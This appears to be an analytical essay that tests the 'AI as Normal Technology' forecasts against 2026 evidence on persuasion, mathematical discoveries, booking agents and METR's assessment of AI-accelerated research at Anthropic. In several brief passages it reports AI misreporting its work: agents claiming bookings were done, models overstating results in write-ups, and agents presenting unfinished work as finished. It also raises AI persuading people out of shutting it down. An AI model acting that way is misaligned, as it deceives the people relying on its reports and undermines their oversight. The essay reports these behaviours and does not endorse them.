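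The prediction is still open because Hackenburg and colleagues tested trained persuaders without a real loss, while Liu and colleagues tested a small loss without trained persuaders. Based on both studies, it will probably fail if deception counts. Researchers could test it by giving people £50 to keep, having either an AI or an experienced salesperson try to talk them into a bad investment, and returning the money afterwards. If the AI succeeded 50% more often than the salespeople, the prediction would be wrong.

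Such a result would damage Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety more than their argument about the economy. They say that AI is much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded, because it is then unlikely to talk people out of shutting it down. AI can also do damage without being more persuasive than a skilled con artist, since one operator can run thousands of conversations at once.

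### Discoveries before 2029

In the Asterisk statement of November 2025, both camps wrote that AI in early 2029 would probably not be able to discover new science independently. Less than a year later, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of setting true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches in the worst case. OpenAI released a refutation with a computer-checked proof in October 2026. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's refutation with no human input. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis,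 a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

The statement makes no exception for mathematics, and complexity theory is a branch of computer science, though a defender could still object that mathematics needs no experiments and so isn't science. People had also built many other results on the hypothesis, much as scientists build on a well-supported theory. The developer reports no human input, which makes it harder to deny that the AI worked independently. Taken in its ordinary sense, the forecast has failed more than two years before its deadline.

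The failure counts against both camps, and professional forecasters did no better. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize.

The discoveries have little direct bearing on whether AI diffuses slowly. A proof that 3-SAT is easier than people thought does not speed up any company's software until someone turns it into a practical program. Even then it may not help, because the result describes how running time grows as problems get ever larger, not how long problems of the size businesses face will take. The failed forecast matters more as a sign of how badly both sides judged the pace of invention. A discovery in an experimental science would be harder to reconcile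 with the essay. If by early 2029 AI had chosen questions in biology or chemistry, directed the experiments and produced several findings that independent laboratories confirmed, the need for real-world trials would seem to limit research less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, though any resulting drug would still face years of trials.

### A flight to Paris

The same statement makes a weaker prediction about booking a flight to Paris. Its signers would not be very surprised if AI still failed at this by the end of 2029, so success would not contradict them. The AI is held to the standard of a human travel agent, who may pick an inconvenient departure time but will not book a flight to London instead. The signers imagine it failing by getting lost on a web page, booking nothing and then falsely claiming to have finished.

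An AI agent will struggle to match a human travel agent's reliability because small errors accumulate. Suppose a booking takes 20 steps, such as choosing the date and entering the passenger's name, and the AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it completes only 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, of its bookings. To fail on only one booking in a thousand, it could get only about one step in 20,000 wrong. An agent that catches and repairs its errors could make them much more often and still meet that standard, which is why Ajeya Cotra expects reliability to arrive quickly once models learn to correct themselves. It takes about 3,000 bookings without a failure to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, so a benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't show that an agent is this reliable.

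Narayanan's own test was whether a general assistant that people wanted to use for such errands would appear in 2025 or 2026. In 2026, Meta released an agent called Muse and OpenAI released one called Dots. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to Fortune, and on 2 December OpenAI opened it to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

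Narayanan's condition is therefore nearly met. Such assistants exist within the period he named, and millions of people want to try one. Sign-ups don't measure how often the agents get a booking right or how many people still use them after the first week. By mid-2026, Narayanan's group had found that agents' reliability was improving much more slowly than their accuracy.

AI could also spread quickly in consumer errands, because a person who hands over their travel plans doesn't have to reorganize a firm or wait for a regulator. Narayanan would have to change his mind in the way he described if, by the end of 2027, most people who set up these assistants let them spend money every week without checking each purchase, and the companies' refund records showed about as few mistakes as a travel agent makes. That result would be evidence against the claim that AI can become reliable only slowly,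 but not against the claim that hospitals and courts will take decades to change.

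## AI research inside the AI companies

AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for customers or regulators to agree, and their staff get new models before anyone else. Consumer agents, by contrast, won't change much until millions of people trust them with money. Critics of the normal-technology thesis therefore expect the first large effects in AI companies' own research. Scott Alexander's case for rapid transformation depends on such effects, and so does Ajeya Cotra's fear that little will happen for years and then a great deal at once.

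Narayanan and Kapoor give this evidence unusual weight because they accept that broad deference to AI inside these companies, or recursive self-improvement, would count against their view. In his conversation with Cotra, however, Narayanan predicts gradual effects on the rest of the world "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

The concession and the prediction are more compatible than they seem. The deference Cotra described extended beyond research to procurement and large sums of money. A company that quickly handed control of those to AI would have reorganized itself around it, which is the stage Narayanan expects to take longest. Faster research alone would not show that a company had reorganized this way.

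### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at an AI company's research came in November 2026. METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

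The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the best models do.

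METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old speed, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. At METR's low figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives about 1.24. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

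A jump of this size also happened earlier, when AI agents could do far less research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score from any company began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. A new training method can apparently nearly double the pace by itself.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes further limits that METR names. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. But the figure would soon be too low if AI took over more of the research.

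Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal Slack polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research made a similar objection to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, and guessed that researchers' labor was really sped up about 1.55 times.

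Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this increase that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some colleagues at METR disagree. In the large GitHub study, the developers who tripled their code with autocomplete published only about 10% more releases, which is a reason to doubt the calculation.

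Outsiders cannot check METR's assessment, which is its greatest weakness. In a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic had the right to redact anything and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's staff also disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence.

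There are still reasons to take the verdict seriously. METR accepts no payment from the companies it studies, and in May it had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its own conclusions (METR, 2026). Anthropic's public statements had also erred toward caution. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

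Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling counts as "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the company had already crossed that threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

AI is therefore probably speeding up research at Anthropic, by an amount that could be anywhere from a fifth to more than double.

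### Long tasks and real work

METR's other measure, the *time horizon*, does not require access to any company. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

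The models did much worse on the tasks in the same update that require judgment. They designed no new tests of AI that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

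Naam compares such charts with records from inside AI companies. Agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80 percent success rate. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times sooner.

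How long a task OpenAI's agents can handle depends heavily on the choice of an 80 percent success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what AI can do and what it does dependably.

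This evidence is weaker support for the idea that the gap will last. In March the agents had completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October they completed 35 percent of the longer tasks, a higher rate than they had achieved on tasks half as long seven months earlier. At METR's rate, task length would have grown almost fourfold in that time, while OpenAI's figures show only that it more than doubled. Naam finds that growth at the 80 percent level was far slower than the forecasts.

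Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Work at OpenAI | Estimated success of agents working alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
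| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI's researchers want these tools. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. But people still plan the experiments, and they still have to fix work that agents wrongly presented as finished.

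No one has described anything close to the deference Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine. Staff at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. If AI-written code were enough to double the pace of research, every leading company should have noticed. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

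Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models, or to help that is real but too small to change the index's trend. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements.

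In the 88 percent figure, one sentence of guidance from an engineer counts the same as half a day of programming, so the figure could stay high even if the human share of the work shrank to very little.

### Can AI supply the idea?

Most of this evidence concerns tasks that were already specified. Narayanan's doubts are about the creative part of research, which two studies from 2026 tested.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

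Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

These failures seem at odds with AI's results on the Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT. One explanation is that proofs are easier to check than training methods. A computer can verify each step of a proof, so an AI can try a vast number of ideas and keep the one that works. Testing a training method requires training a model, which takes time and money, so a researcher needs good judgment about which ideas to try. If this is right, the mathematical discoveries are weak evidence of how soon AI will direct AI research.

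Two questions and one training method are a small sample, though, and companies have released stronger models since. The tests are also useful only for a short time, because once the human answer is in a model's training data, nobody can tell whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

### Three claims that people run together

METR's assessment is mostly evidence about whether AI speeds up AI research. It provides less evidence about whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups, or whether it overcomes barriers outside the laboratory.

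In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team that automating part of the work would make progress faster, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's definition counts a doubling as dramatic, so METR's estimate puts their shared forecast in doubt. The estimate may also have surprised people on the other side. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi.

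A single measurement showing that AI has roughly doubled a company's rate of progress does not show whether the rate will keep rising. It could stay at double, so that the company makes two years of its old progress every year. Or better models could speed up the research that produces the next models, raising the rate to, for example, three times the old one and then five. Thezvi notes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but the extrapolation assumes that the rate will keep rising.

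Something else could become the bottleneck instead, most likely the computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of human work and four of waiting for training runs. If AI did the human work instantly, the project would still take four weeks, so research could go at most 2.5 times as fast. AI might raise this limit by choosing better experiments and needing fewer of them. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck within the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

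Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is compatible with self-improving AI, which Narayanan now accepts might come soon. They argue that better models, however quickly they arrive, cannot remove the need for trials on patients, changes in the law, reorganized firms and feedback from real use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they go further and say that these outside bottlenecks will stop self-improvement from leading to superintelligence.

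So far, no evidence contradicts "AI as Normal Technology" on this point. Americans' use of generative AI kept growing at the same steady rate up to May 2026, even though Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled by then. This is weak support, because the models behind much of the measured speed-up were still unreleased, and because Cotra's back-loaded scenario also predicts no acceleration in use yet.

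### What a company could disclose

The most useful disclosure would test Narayanan's own condition for changing his views. AI companies could publish, and an outside auditor could confirm, the share of their decisions about research directions, computing budgets, hiring and purchases that AI makes without a person's approval. If AI made most of these decisions at two or more leading companies by the end of 2028, and those companies were doing well, Narayanan would have to change his views in the way he described. A fall in DeepMind's 88 percent figure would be an earlier but much weaker sign, because writing code is carrying out decisions, not making them.

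To test whether the speed-up is self-reinforcing, METR or a similar group would have to repeat its measurement about every six months with the same method. A rise from about twice the old rate in 2026 to four times by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence that it is. It would help to include open-ended tests like Epoch AI's, using human methods too recent for the models to know.

Those results would sharpen the dispute but not settle it. The thesis itself would be seriously weakened if the faster research then produced models that worked dependably in unfamiliar fields without a long period of learning from use there. For example, reliability, which Narayanan's group had found to be rising slowly, might rise by 30 percentage points in a single year on tasks such as bookkeeping or processing insurance claims, and most firms in those fields might reorganize within two years of the models'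 release. Research inside the AI companies would then have removed a barrier that Narayanan expects only real-world use to remove.

Much of this is already politically possible. The Asterisk statement calls for transparency about AI development, and Narayanan told Cotra that he strongly supported measuring how companies use AI internally. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published the trend in one measure of its *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, in November and urged other companies to do the same. McCandlish's reason for secrecy applies to what drives Anthropic's speed-up, but much less to how many decisions the company leaves to AI, because a rival could not use that number to train a better model.
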